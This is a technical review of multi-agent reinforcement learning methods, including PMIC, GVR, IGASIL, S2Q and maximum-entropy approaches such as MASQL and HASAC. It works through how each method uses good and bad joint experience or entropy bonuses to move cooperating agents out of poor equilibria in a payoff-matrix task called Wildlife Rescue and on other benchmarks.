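The agents need the buffers and estimators only during training. On a robot task with six agents, PMIC took 31 seconds per 1,000 steps, compared with 24 for MADDPG alone and 183 for VM3-AC.

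Small bonus weights can have large effects in Wildlife Rescue because the matrix reward arrives only at the last of 60 steps. A discount factor of 0.95 reduces that reward to less than 5% of its value at the first step, so the difference between catching the tiger (11) and the deer (7) is worth only 0.19 there. A bonus of 0.01 at every step adds up to the same amount. The paper's weights for this task are α = 0.001 and β = 0.1, so a difference of 0.1 in CLUB's estimate at each step is enough to offset the tiger's whole advantage.

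### The sorting rule on the payoff matrix

If both agents start by choosing A, B and C at random, the average reward in the matrix is about −2.8. Seven of the nine cells exceed this, so the superior buffer at first accepts nearly everything except the two cells worth −30. As the agents move towards C and then B, the average rises and the buffer becomes more selective. It then mostly stores the same steps towards (B,B) that the reward already encourages.

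Once the team has settled at (B,B), each new episode earns 7, which only equals the recent average, so it goes into the inferior buffer. CLUB then learns to recognise (B,B), and PMIC breaks the convention by reducing the team's reward for playing it.

Exploration can delay the break from (B,B). If one episode in 50 ends with a reward of −30 and the rest earn 7, the average falls to about 6.3, so an episode worth 7 is above average. It counts as superior as long as the superior buffer contains anything worth less than 7. PMIC therefore encourages (B,B) until the superior buffer is full of 7s, and then begins to treat it as inferior. Once both buffers contain (B,B), the outcome depends on the weights. The penalty should outweigh the encouragement in Wildlife Rescue, where β is 100 times α.

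The penalty has no preferred direction. Suppose that 90% of the inferior buffer is (B,B), with the remainder spread as below, and that CLUB's network has learned these proportions exactly. CLUB's score for a joint action is then the log of its share of the buffer minus the average log share:

| Joint action | Share of inferior buffer | CLUB score | Change in reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B,B) | 90% | 0.36 | −0.04 |
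| (B,C) or (C,B) | 4% each | −2.76 | +0.28 |
| (C,C) | 1% | −4.14 | +0.41 |
| each of the five cells with an A | 0.2% each | −5.75 | +0.58 |

The bonus for (A,B), which costs the team 30 points, is the same as for (A,A), which earns 11. CLUB's score depends on how often a joint action appears among the inferior episodes, not on how bad it was. (The true mutual information in this one-state game is zero. The scores also average to zero over the buffer, but individual actions still receive different ones.)

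An agent that leaves (B,B) on its own loses 1 point by switching to C and 37 by switching to A, so a penalty strong enough to move the team is likely to move it to C first. In this one-step game, that takes a β above about 0.32. Moving to C helps because the team can reach (A,A) more easily from there than from B, but the agents still have to try A at the same time. If they do, the episode, with its return of 11, enters the superior buffer and stays there until better episodes fill the buffer. It has little influence at first because it is one of up to 6,000 entries.

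The same rule also works against the best convention. When a team always plays (A,A), its recent average is 11, and a new episode that also returns 11 does not exceed it. Even if exploration lowers the average, new optimal episodes count as inferior once the superior buffer holds only 11s. The inferior buffer then fills with (A,A) episodes, and the team loses reward for playing its best joint action.

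The optimum, (A,A), may survive this because an agent that leaves it unilaterally loses at least 11 points, compared with 1 for leaving (B,B). If the inferior buffer has the same proportions and agents usually deviate to C, any β between about 0.32 and 3.5 would dislodge the team from (B,B) but not from (A,A). No such range would exist in a game where an agent loses little by leaving the best convention and a lot by leaving the worse one. None of PMIC's published experiments isolates this effect.

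The inequality must be strict, as it is in the paper's text and pseudocode and on the slides. If ties counted as superior, a team stuck at exactly 7 would put every new episode of its convention into the superior buffer, and CLUB would never learn to penalise it. The documentation for Li and colleagues' released code lists settings for α, β and how often the estimators train, but none that reduces the penalty once a team stops improving.

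### Noisy returns

In most tasks, the same joint behaviour earns slightly different returns each time, so exact ties are rare. If a settled team's returns vary at random around a fixed average, the chance that the next episode after n episodes ranks among the best K so far is about K/n. With a superior buffer of 1,000 episodes, about one new episode in 10 enters it after 10,000 episodes, and one in 100 after 100,000. The lucky episodes go into the superior buffer and the rest into the inferior one, although the agents behaved the same way in all of them. The two estimators then push the same behaviour in opposite directions, and their weights again determine which has the stronger effect.

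Noise can also rank episodes in the wrong order. If the returns in the matrix game varied with a standard deviation of 4, a (B,B) episode would have a higher return than an (A,A) episode about 24% of the time. The 50-step stretches used for the robots may have a similar problem, since a stretch that starts from a standstill will probably earn less than one that starts at full speed, even under the same policy.

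### Results on the benchmarks

Li and colleagues compared PMIC with its rivals on three groups of tasks:

| Tasks | Seeds | Rivals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six small simulated tasks: Wildlife Rescue, covering landmarks, and chasing prey with 3, 6, 12 or 24 predators | 10 | MADDPG, SIC, VM3-AC, MASAC (an entropy method) and others | PMIC with MADDPG had the highest average return on all six |
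| Two simulated-robot tasks, in which each agent controls some of the joints and senses only those | 10 | SIC, VM3-AC, MASAC and two methods designed for such robots | PMIC with MADDPG had the highest return, and a t-test found the difference significant |
| Six StarCraft battle maps | 5 | RODE, a strong method that assigns roles to agents | PMIC with RODE learned faster and won more often than RODE alone |

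The largest task had 24 predators, each of which could see only a short distance. Only PMIC and VM3-AC learned to cooperate on it, and VM3-AC took three times as long. PMIC also improved QMIX on three StarCraft maps and MASAC on both the small tasks and the robots.

Most of these results measure learning speed and final performance, and are only indirect evidence that agents escaped a poor convention. The predators received 10 for a capture and no penalty for a failed attempt, and the StarCraft maps used their standard rewards. Of these tasks, only Wildlife Rescue has a payoff table with a known inferior equilibrium.

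The weights that worked best also varied with the task. For the robots, Li and colleagues chose α = 0.1 and a β of 0.001 or less, so nearly all the guidance came from the superior buffer. For Wildlife Rescue, they set β to 100 times α. They advise raising β when a team could get stuck in several kinds of coordination, and α when it can improve smoothly from poor coordination to good. Choosing the weights therefore requires knowing which kind of task it is or trying many combinations.

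### Why the entropy methods failed on Wildlife Rescue

In the main comparison on Wildlife Rescue, MASAC and VM3-AC never learned to catch any animal. Li and colleagues attributed this to the double Q-learning both methods use, rather than to their bonuses for random or correlated behaviour. Double Q-learning trains two critics and takes the lower of their value estimates to avoid overestimating. In Wildlife Rescue, failed coordination can bring a 30-point penalty, and successes are rare at first. If one critic estimates the value of a joint capture at 9 and the other, which has learned more from failures, estimates it at −5, the agents act on −5.

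Li and colleagues checked this in three ways. Changing the weight of MASAC's entropy bonus did not help, even when they set it to zero. Removing the second critic let MASAC earn positive rewards. Adding a second critic to MADDPG, which has no entropy bonus, made it learn more slowly and perform much worse.

The test that compared VM3-AC, SIC, PMIC and MADDPG used a single critic for all the methods, so it is the fairer comparison on this task. The main Wildlife Rescue results are weak evidence about entropy bonuses, because the way MASAC and VM3-AC estimated values put the tiger, deer and cat out of reach whatever their bonuses did.

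### Which parts of PMIC matter

Li and colleagues tested whether PMIC needs both of its terms by removing each in turn. The full method learned faster and reached higher returns than versions that only maximised or only minimised mutual information. Performance also fell when they replaced the sorted buffers with ordinary ones that hold every kind of episode. With mixed data, neither estimator can distinguish behaviour the team should repeat from behaviour it should avoid.

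Another test kept PMIC's buffers but replaced its measure of coordination with those of earlier methods, including VM3-AC's mutual information between pairs of actions and SIC's mutual information between the signal and the joint policy. PMIC's measure gave the best results. Li and colleagues also checked what MINE had learned on a two-agent walking robot by saving the superior buffer and MINE every 100,000 steps. MINE gave higher values to later, better buffers when it trained on the superior buffer, but about the same value to good and bad ones when it trained without sorting trajectories, as VM3-AC does.

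PMIC also beat GASIL (Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning), which trains a classifier to tell stored good trajectories from the team's current ones and rewards agents when the classifier mistakes their current trajectories for good ones. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to PMIC's inferior buffer, since GASIL doesn't learn from bad episodes, and partly to the difficulty of training such classifiers.

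### Direct tests of guidance and escape

Two experiments on Wildlife Rescue come closest to testing PMIC's central claim. In one, Li and colleagues collected a set of episodes in which both agents caught the tiger and another in which both caught the cat. They trained a separate MINE estimator on each set and used each estimator to reward a new MADDPG team from the start of training. The team guided by tiger episodes quickly learned to catch the tiger, while the team guided by cat episodes settled on a sub-optimal behaviour.

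The second result is striking because catching the cat together is not an equilibrium in the matrix. If the guided team did settle on the cat, the bonus was strong enough to sustain a behaviour that the reward alone would have led the team to abandon. A bonus this strong also makes the sorting rule important, because early in training the superior buffer contains a lot of mediocre coordination.

The first result shows that a team can learn from good examples. The researchers supplied those examples, so the experiment doesn't show that a team stuck on the deer would find the tiger on its own.

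In the other experiment, Li and colleagues trained a policy for 2 million steps until it had settled on catching lower-value animals, then switched on the inferior term with several values of β. The team's reward gradually rose above that of a team without the penalty. This is the most direct evidence that penalising familiar behaviour can move a team out of a poor convention. However, it comes from a single task, and the team may not have learned to catch the tiger, since switching from the cat to the deer would also raise its average reward.

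Li and colleagues acknowledge three limitations. They do not analyze theoretically whether PMIC converges or reaches the optimum. Its performance depends heavily on the weights α and β, which they tuned separately for each task using values between 0.0001 and 1, and it drops when either weight is too high or too low. They also describe their method of separating good data from bad as relatively simple, and suggest more accurate sorting and automatic tuning of the weights as future work.

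## How else have good and bad joint experiences been used?

PMIC copies good episodes and avoids bad ones, judging both by their returns. Other methods use only part of this design or replace a buffer with something else. When a team at (B,B) has tried (A,A) on a rare occasion, storing good experience keeps it from forgetting that joint action, while handling bad experience keeps the −30 from driving the agents away from A.

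### Changing the targets of bad joint actions

GVR (Greedy-based Value Representation), the method of Wan and colleagues, has a superior buffer but no inferior one. It builds on VDN and QMIX and leaves their restricted estimates as they are. Instead, it changes the numbers that the estimates have to fit. A joint action counts as superior if its return beats that of the current greedy joint action by a set margin, and as inferior otherwise. Superior actions keep their true returns as training targets. All inferior actions get the same target, a little below the greedy action's estimated value Q(greedy):

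target = Q(greedy) − α|Q(greedy)|

Wan and colleagues call this inferior target shaping. Suppose a team in Wildlife Rescue is stuck at (B,B) and values it correctly at 7. With α = 0.2, the setting in their main experiments, the targets become:

| Target (true reward) | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 11 (11) | 5.6 (−30) | 5.6 (0) |
| **Agent 1: B** | 5.6 (−30) | 7 (7) | 5.6 (6) |
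| **Agent 1: C** | 5.6 (0) | 5.6 (6) | 5.6 (5) |

The −30 penalty no longer lowers the estimate for action A. Wan and colleagues prove that shaping always makes the best joint action a stable point, so a team that finds it can stay there.

However, shaping alone does not move the team off (B,B). If each agent explores uniformly 10% of the time, both play A in only one of every 900 plays, and the fit still ranks (B,B) highest. By Wan and colleagues' formula, the agents would have to explore more than 51% of the time in this matrix.

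Superior experience replay supplies the missing examples. The superior buffer holds 300 trajectories in the larger tasks, and those that beat the greedy value by the widest margin have priority. Each update combines 32 trajectories from the ordinary buffer with one from the superior buffer. The superior one has a weight w, which must satisfy

w > (α/e)(η₂ − η₁) − η₁

Here e is the superior action's advantage over the greedy one, as a fraction of the greedy value. There are n agents with m actions each, and the exploration rate is ε. As before, η₁ = (ε/m)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that an agent's partners all explore their parts of the better joint action. η₂ = (1 − ε + ε/m)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that they all play their greedy actions.

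In Wildlife Rescue, e is 4/7 and the weight w must exceed about 0.28. The required weight never rises above α/e for any number of agents. The four-agent example needs a weight of about 0.2 with the separate buffer, compared with 659 without it. Reweighting the ordinary buffer multiplies a tiny number of good samples, whereas a separate buffer adds a fixed amount of them to every update.

The formula assumes one superior joint action at a time. Several at once can pull the estimates in different directions and leave the poor convention in place, so GVR replays only one superior trajectory per update. The buffer also cannot replay what the team has never tried. In four-agent matrix games, GVR sometimes missed the optimum when exploration was low.

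With enough exploration, GVR was the only method tested whose median return reached the optimum of 8 on all three matrix games, which had 9, 216 and 20,736 cells. It also succeeded at all three levels of punishment tested in a predator–prey task that punishes solo captures, while weighted QMIX, the next best method, succeeded only at the mildest, −2.

In ablations with a punishment of −2, superior replay and target shaping each helped on their own. At −5, superior replay alone failed because the punishments still dominated the estimates. Replaying good experience can therefore fail when miscoordination is heavily punished, unless the method also changes how bad experience affects learning.

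### Telling a better action from a lucky estimate

GVR trains several central critics to estimate the value of the current greedy behaviour and accepts an action as superior only if its return exceeds their average estimate by three standard deviations. If the critics' errors followed a normal distribution, an inferior action would pass this test about 0.135% of the time.

This caution can make GVR miss the optimum. If the critics' estimates for (B,B) have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold is 8.5 and (A,A) passes. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the threshold is 11.5, and GVR gives (A,A) the same low target as the cells worth −30. The threshold falls as the critics' estimates converge, but they are estimates of the average return, so a lucky episode can still pass when rewards are noisy, much as it can enter PMIC's superior buffer.

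The results were mixed. In Wan and colleagues' tuning experiments, three standard deviations balanced optimality and stability. On some StarCraft maps that demand a lot of exploration, GVR did better without the critics, using its own value estimates to classify actions. The critics and the value function often disagreed about which actions were superior, which Wan and colleagues give as the reason for the worse results with the critics.

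### Rewarding resemblance to past successes

An earlier method has a buffer of good experience and no special treatment of bad experience at all. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Independent Generative Adversarial Self-Imitation Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, introduced IGASIL, a version of GASIL in which each agent learns from its own observations, actions and rewards and never sees its partners' policies. Training repeats these steps for each agent:

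1. The agent stores its record of the episode in a normal buffer.
2. It also offers the episode, along with randomly chosen stretches of it, to a small positive buffer that keeps only the entries with the highest returns.
3. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to tell samples in the positive buffer from samples in the normal one. Its output D is the estimated probability that a sample came from the positive buffer.
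4. The agent adds an imitation reward, log D − log(1 − D), to the task reward and updates its policy.

The imitation reward is positive for behaviour that is more common in the positive buffer than in the normal one, and negative for behaviour that is less common there. Its weight grows during training, on the assumption that later successes are more worth copying. Because the agents share a reward, they rank whole episodes identically, so they tend to imitate the same past successes without communicating.

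The matrix shows a weak point in this coordination. Suppose an agent's positive buffer holds one (A,A) episode and 99 (B,B) episodes. Its normal buffer holds 1,000 episodes, including the same (A,A) episode and 40 in which the agent played A and its partner did not. A perfect discriminator given only the agent's own action gives A a reward of log(1%/4.1%), or about −1.4. One given the joint action would give (A,A) a reward of log(1%/0.1%), or about +2.3. The agent is therefore penalized for playing A, despite the team's one great success with it, until enough (A,A) episodes accumulate. In the real task, the agents can see one another's positions, which lets the discriminator distinguish some of these cases.

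Three years before PMIC, Hao and colleagues tested IGASIL on Wildlife Rescue with the payoffs used throughout this report. Over five seeds, IGASIL learned to catch the tiger, while MADDPG and its single-agent counterpart DDPG settled on the cat. This is direct evidence that remembering good episodes can help a team reach the better equilibrium in this game. However, the agents started from scratch, so the experiment does not show that a team can escape a convention it has already settled on.

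In two StarCraft battles, Hao and colleagues also measured what each part of the buffer added:

| Win rate | Five marines | Two dragoons and three zealots |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | 45% | 23% |
| With a positive buffer of whole episodes | 85% | 76% |
| IGASIL, which also stores parts of episodes | 96% | 87% |
| COMA, a method with a central critic | 81% | 47% |

Most of the gain came from storing good episodes. Storing parts of episodes added another 11 points in both battles, since a lost battle can still contain a well-fought stretch.

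### Deciding whose success to copy

When agents share a reward, it is unclear which of them earned it, so copying a successful episode also copies whatever the idle agents were doing. *Selective Learning for Sample-Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Sparse Reward Tasks* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called MASL. After a success, each agent in turn takes a step back, and MASL checks whether the team's reward changes. It adds an agent's trajectory to a high-value buffer only if that agent's step back changed the reward.

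MASL then trains a model to work backwards from these successes. Given a valuable observation, the model generates an action that could have led to it and the observation before that action, then repeats this to build a plausible path. All the agents learn to imitate these paths, so when one agent makes a discovery, the others can learn to reach the same place from elsewhere.

On a task where agents collect resources from several pools, MASL learned faster than six other methods, including IGASIL. Compared with a version of MADDPG built for larger teams, its sample efficiency was 8.8% higher with five agents and 30.2% higher with 20. MASL policies trained with five agents completed 36% of targets when run with 30, compared with 24.7% for the MADDPG version. The hard part of these tasks is finding any reward. In Wildlife Rescue, the step-back test would credit both agents whether they caught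 the deer or the tiger, because either capture fails if one agent steps back. The test identifies which agents contributed to a success, but not whether a better one exists.

Su and Aouf (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-UAV Navigation in Complex Environments via Systematic Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give team successes more weight than individual ones. Two simulated drones must each reach a goal in a maze. Episodes in which both arrive, no more than 100 steps apart, go into a cooperative buffer. If only one arrives, its trajectory goes into a smaller individual buffer. The drones learn to reproduce stored actions directly, and individual successes count a third as much as team ones. The overall weight on this imitation rises from 0.03 to 0.40 as the cooperative buffer fills, so a few early successes have little influence. Quotas for each maze and each pair of start and goal positions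 stop easy successes from crowding out hard ones.

On one maze with many dead ends, both drones arrived in 80% of test episodes, compared with 55% for MAPPO and 50% for MASAC, two standard methods. Each figure comes from only 20 episodes, so the gap over MAPPO is five episodes. Two equally good methods would show a gap at least that large about 18% of the time.

The training curves are more informative about the buffers. Without the buffers, the team's success rate stayed near zero for the first 800 episodes, apart from brief rises that collapsed, whereas with them it was between 30% and 45% almost from the start. A rule that takes over the controls when a drone is stuck mattered at least as much, since success ended at about 40% without it. The traps in these mazes are also mostly places where one drone gets lost, rather than conventions that neither partner can abandon on its own.

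### Keeping second-best joint actions available

All these methods focus on the best behaviour found so far. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jo, Lee and Han (2026) argue that a team should also remember the next-best joint actions, because the joint action that looks best changes as the value estimates improve. They trained QMIX and weighted QMIX on a matrix where (A,A) gave 8, (B,B) 7 and (C,C) 6, then swapped the rewards for (A,A) and (C,C). QMIX failed before and after the swap, and weighted QMIX failed to move to (C,C) once it had become the best choice.

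Jo, Lee and Han's method, S2Q (Successive Sub-value Q-learning), learns several value functions in sequence. The main one is trained to find the best joint action. The next trains on the same targets, except that the value of the action already found is sharply reduced, so its maximum falls on the second-best action. Another trains with the values of both earlier actions reduced. They prove that if rewards are bounded and the reduction is large enough, each function's maximum is the next-best joint action according to a separate, unrestricted estimate of joint values.

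At each step during training, the team picks one of these functions, and is more likely to pick those with higher values. The agents share information so that they all pick the same one, since otherwise they would play parts of different plans. After training, each agent uses only the main function and its own observations.

On six hard StarCraft maps, S2Q won 73.4% of battles on average and QMIX 43.9%. The variants show why the design works:

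| Variant | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| S2Q | 73.4% |
| Learns the alternatives but never plays them in training | 55.2% |
| Picks among the alternatives with equal probability | 48.1% |
| Agents pick separately | 46.2% |

Agents that picked alternatives separately did barely better than QMIX. The alternatives help mainly when the team tries them together, which agents exploring independently at (B,B) almost never do. Two alternatives worked better than one or three, and Jo and colleagues suggest that a larger number destabilises learning.

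S2Q can only retain joint actions whose value it already estimates highly. In Wildlife Rescue, a team that has rarely played (A,A) might still undervalue it, and its three candidates would then be (B,B) at 7 and (B,C) and (C,B) at 6. The temperature would also need adjusting for these payoffs. At 0.1, which worked best on StarCraft, the team would choose a candidate worth one point less than the best about once for every 22,000 times it chose the best.

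### Can imitation lock in a mediocre convention?

The designs differ in what they keep and in whether they do anything about bad experience:

| Method | What it keeps | Test of quality | Use of good experience | Use of bad experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMIC | Good and bad episodes | Return against recent average and buffer's lowest | Rewards resemblance | Penalises resemblance |
| GVR | Good episodes | Return against greedy value plus 3σ | Replays with extra weight | Gives all of it one mild target |
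| IGASIL | Best episodes and parts of them | Highest returns | Rewards resemblance | Only contrasts it with the good |
| MASL | Contributors' trajectories | Effect of stepping back | Imitates reconstructed paths | None |
| Drone buffers | Team and individual successes | How many drones arrived | Copies actions | None |
| S2Q | Value functions for the top joint actions | Estimated value | Plays the candidates together | None |

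Methods that only copy good experiences have a weakness when rewards are deceptive, meaning that a mediocre reward is easier to find than the best one. The agents' first successes are then mediocre, and as the agents imitate them, they explore less and become less likely to find anything better. If imitation cuts each agent's use of A from 5% to 1%, the chance that both play it at once falls from 1 in 400 to 1 in 10,000.

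Hao and colleagues produced an example of this while comparing two ways of training IGASIL. They filled each agent's positive buffer with 32 demonstrations of catching the cat, which earns a reward of 5. Both versions learned to catch the cat and kept doing so, although catching the tiger still earned 11 and a single tiger episode would have entered the buffer. The result agrees with Li and colleagues' experiment with an estimator trained on cat episodes.

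Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Policies with Soft Self-Generated Guidance*, attribute the problem to two causes: stored successes are often accidental and far from optimal, and a learner explores only a small region around what it already knows. Their method, POSE, uses stored trajectories as a loose guide. It penalises an agent only when the distance between the places it visits and those in its stored trajectories exceeds a limit, so the agent can act freely within that limit. When the agent finds a better trajectory, it replaces the worst one in the store. A separate training step pushes several learners towards different regions.

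In one maze, an apple worth 2 was closer to the start than a treasure worth 10. Plain PPO and PPO with ordinary self-imitation settled for the apple, while POSE reached the treasure. PPO with a bonus for exploring rarely visited places also found the treasure, but learned less stably. In a continuous version with a simulated swimmer, the nearer goal was worth 200 and the better one 500. POSE reached the better goal almost every time within 200 rounds of training, while PPO with self-imitation often settled for the nearer one. These comparisons test the loose guidance and the push for variety together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

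The reply depends on better behaviour lying near the stored behaviour. In a closed maze, some limit is always wide enough to include better behaviour, but a limit wide enough to reach a distant goal gives little guidance. The reply also does not solve the partner problem. Wang and colleagues' learners each act in a separate copy of the maze, so none of them loses anything when another behaves differently. In Wildlife Rescue, even if the limit lets an agent move from the deer to the tiger, the team still loses 37 points unless its partner moves there too.

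Another remedy is to start with weak imitation and strengthen it over time. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, tested self-imitation with this schedule in single language-model agents. When a 32-billion-parameter model replayed its few early successes at full strength, the entropy of its policy collapsed and it stopped exploring new ways of using its tools. Strengthening imitation gradually and filtering what the model learned from prevented the collapse. Combined with a temporary reward for using tools, these changes raised a smaller model's success rate from 72.8% to 88.9% on simulated household tasks and from 56.8% to 77.5% on a simulated shopping site. Su and Aouf use a similar schedule for their drones, but they tie the strength of imitation to the number of team successes, so it would still reach full strength if the buffer filled with mediocre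 ones.

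## Can an entropy bonus move a team out of a poor equilibrium?

In Wildlife Rescue, an entropy bonus moves a team away from (B,B), but towards C instead of A. The bonus leads to the best joint action only if each agent's part in it also does well with a partner who acts at random, or if the agents explore joint actions together instead of randomising independently.

### The maximum-entropy objective

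An ordinary learner maximises its expected return. A maximum-entropy learner maximises the return plus a payment for randomness at every step:

J_τ(π) = E[ Σₜ ( rₜ + τ Σᵢ H(πᵢ(·|sₜ)) ) ]

H(πᵢ(·|sₜ)) is the entropy of agent i's policy in the current state, and τ is the temperature, the weight on that entropy. These methods measure entropy in nats, so an agent that picks among three actions with equal probability has an entropy of about 1.10. Setting τ = 0 gives the ordinary objective.

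The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Suppose that action a is worth Q(a) and the agent picks it with probability p(a). The objective's slope with respect to p(a) is Q(a) − τ log p(a) − τ. At the optimum, this slope must be the same for every action, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one action to another. Solving for p(a) gives the softmax policy:

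p(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/τ)

The agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose an action as one whose value is lower by the temperature τ. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a low one makes the agent pick its best action almost every time.

In a team, Q(a) is an average over the partners' actions. If every agent plays the softmax policy against the others, the team is at a quantal response equilibrium, a concept McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. No agent can then raise J_τ by changing its policy alone. This is the Nash condition with entropy added, and like the Nash condition, it does not cover changes by several agents at once.

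### Independent agents at a temperature of 5

Suppose that both agents in Wildlife Rescue start at random and take turns to adopt the softmax policy against each other at τ = 5. Each row below is one agent's reply to the row above it:

| Reply | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 10.5% | 12.0% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 13.0% | 33.9% | 53.1% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 33.8% | 62.0% |
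| Final | 0.6% | 53.7% | 45.7% |

The agents end up earning about 5.8 on average, less than the 7 they would earn at (B,B), and they play (A,A) about once in 27,000 plays. A team that starts at (B,B) ends at the same mixture, so the bonus does move the team away from (B,B), but only by making C about as common as B. Teams that start from random play at temperatures of 1, 3, 4 or 10 also end up mixing mostly B and C.

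The temperature of 5 also allows a better equilibrium, in which each agent plays A about 84% of the time and C almost all the rest, for an average reward of about 7.9. Independent agents that start at random never reach it. The worse mixture scores higher on the objective, with 5.8 in reward and 7.2 in entropy bonus for a total of 13.0, while the better one gets 7.9 and 4.4 for a total of 12.3. Randomising loses much less reward when the agents mix B with C than when A is involved.

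Below a temperature of about 4, the better equilibrium has the higher score, but the agents still settle on B and C because each responds only to its partner's current play. At a temperature of 10, the better equilibrium no longer exists, and even a team that starts out always playing (A,A) drifts to about 10% A, 40% B and 50% C.

### Entropy over joint actions

When agents choose independently, the entropy of the joint policy is the sum of the individual entropies, so a bonus on the joint entropy is the same as a bonus on that sum. The two bonuses differ when the agents can correlate their choices. A single controller could apply the softmax to the nine joint actions and draw one for the whole team. At τ = 5, it would play (A,A) about 37% of the time and (A,B) or (B,A) about once in 5,000 plays, for an average reward of about 7.4.

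This advantage disappears if each agent samples its action independently. Under the controller's distribution, each agent plays A 41% of the time, B 30% and C 29%. With independent sampling, one agent plays A and the other plays B in about a quarter of plays, and the average reward falls to −3.5.

| Temperature | Chance of (A,A) under the joint softmax | Average reward, one joint draw | Average reward, separate draws |
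|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 7.4 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 74% | 9.7 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 97% | 10.8 | 8.9 |

Lowering the temperature closes most of the gap because it puts nearly all the probability on one joint action. Alternatively, the agents can choose in sequence. If agent 2 knows that agent 1 has picked A, it picks A 90% of the time under the joint softmax at τ = 5, and the team earns the full 7.4.

### Multiagent Soft Q-Learning

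Wei and colleagues built their method, Multiagent Soft Q-Learning (MASQL), on the joint softmax. Its training has four parts:

1. A central critic learns the value of each joint action. It values the next state with a soft maximum, τ log ∫ exp(Q/τ), which approaches the ordinary maximum as τ falls.
2. Each agent trains a network that turns its own observation into a whole joint action, including its partner's part, so that the outputs follow the joint softmax.
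3. During play, each agent produces a joint action and performs only its own part of it.
4. The temperature starts high, so that the agents search widely, and then falls quickly until each agent settles on one joint action.

The second step is difficult in games with continuous actions because one cannot list every action and compute the softmax exactly. Wei and colleagues use Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a set of samples towards high-value actions while pushing the samples apart, so that they cover several good regions.

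Wei and colleagues tested MASQL on the game with two reward hills that MADDPG fails to solve. The reward on the better hill is 10 minus the squared distance from its peak, so it is positive only within about 3.2 units of the peak. Almost everywhere else, the reward slopes up towards the worse hill, where the highest reward is 0. They trained for 150 epochs of 100 steps, kept the temperature at 1 for the first 100 epochs, and lowered it to 0.001 over the next 15. Over 50 runs, MASQL reached the better hill 72% of the time and MADDPG never did.

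The result shows that a high early temperature helps when the agents search over joint actions. However, the game has only two agents and one state, and 28% of runs still failed. Wei and colleagues also note that the joint action each agent must model grows with team size.

*Negotiated Reasoning* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) illustrates another weakness of MASQL with a two-agent game. Each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the best outcomes are (1,0) and (0,1). Suppose both agents have learned a correct joint policy that gives each of these outcomes half the time. Each agent independently samples a joint action from that policy and plays its own part, so the team plays all four combinations equally often, and half of its plays are mistakes. Lowering the temperature does not help, because the two best joint actions are equally good. It would help in Wildlife Rescue, where (A,A) is the only optimum.

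### HASAC and updates in sequence

MASAC, the entropy method in the PMIC comparisons, gives each agent its own stochastic policy and updates all the policies at the same time. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) introduced HASAC (Heterogeneous-Agent Soft Actor-Critic), which updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each agent moves towards the softmax of its average joint value, which already accounts for the new policies of the agents updated before it.

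Updating agents one at a time prevents a loss that can occur when they update together. Suppose that in Wildlife Rescue agent 1 plays A and agent 2 plays C, for a reward of 0. Agent 1's best reply to C is B, and agent 2's best reply to A is A. If both switch at once, the team plays (B,A) and loses 30. If agent 2 moves first, the team reaches (A,A) and stays there. If agent 1 moves first, the team goes to (B,C) and then (B,B). Either order avoids the loss, but the order determines which equilibrium the team reaches.

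Liu and colleagues prove that a round of exact updates never lowers the maximum-entropy objective and that the policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium, but they do not prove that this equilibrium is the best one. In a game with one state and one step, such as the matrix, HASAC's exact update is the same turn-taking process as in the table of replies above, so at τ = 5 a random start ends at 54% B and 46% C.

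Their own matrix game gives a more favourable result. Two agents choose among three actions, and the matching pairs (A,A), (B,B) and (C,C) earn 5, 10 and 20. The agents start by playing A 60% of the time and the other actions 20% each. MAPPO and HAPPO, which optimise the reward without this objective, settled on (A,A). The outcome of HASAC depended on the temperature:

| Temperature | Joint behaviour that HASAC reached |
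|---|---|
| 1 | (A,A) every time |
| 5 | (C,C) every time |
| 10 | (C,C) 91% of the time |
| 15 | (C,C) 56% of the time |

The team stayed at the worst of the three equilibria when the entropy bonus was too small, and it played the best one only about half the time when the bonus was too large.

In this game, unlike in Wildlife Rescue, the action in the best equilibrium, C, also appears to be the safest. The frequencies at temperatures of 10 and 15 fit a penalty of 20 for every mismatch, which gives average rewards against a random partner of about −11.7 for A, −10 for B and −6.7 for C. The only obstacle to reaching the best equilibrium is then the agents' initial habit of playing A, which entropy weakens. In Wildlife Rescue, weakening habits makes A look worse.

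The escape at a temperature of 5 is also harder to explain than the one at 10. With the same penalty, exact updates from the starting policy lead to (C,C) at 10 but back to (A,A) at 5. HASAC's success at 5 is therefore probably due in part to the randomness of learning from samples.

HASAC had the best result on 31 of 35 larger tasks. Liu and colleagues tested it on two scenarios from Google Research Football, a simulated football game in which the agents control one team's players. In one scenario the agents run, pass and shoot past a keeper, and the other is a corner kick. HASAC did better on both than MAPPO and HAPPO, which stalled at a win rate of about 80%. Liu and colleagues attribute the stall to too little exploration.

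That explanation is plausible, but the football comparison does not test it separately from other differences between the algorithms. HASAC reuses experience from a replay buffer, while MAPPO and HAPPO learn only from fresh data. The temperatures were also very small, 0.0001 for the first scenario and 0.001 for the corner scenario. At 0.001, an agent chooses an action worth 0.005 more than another about 150 times as often, so the bonus matters only between actions that are nearly equal in value. No payoff table shows that the 80% level is an equilibrium rather than a result of slow learning.

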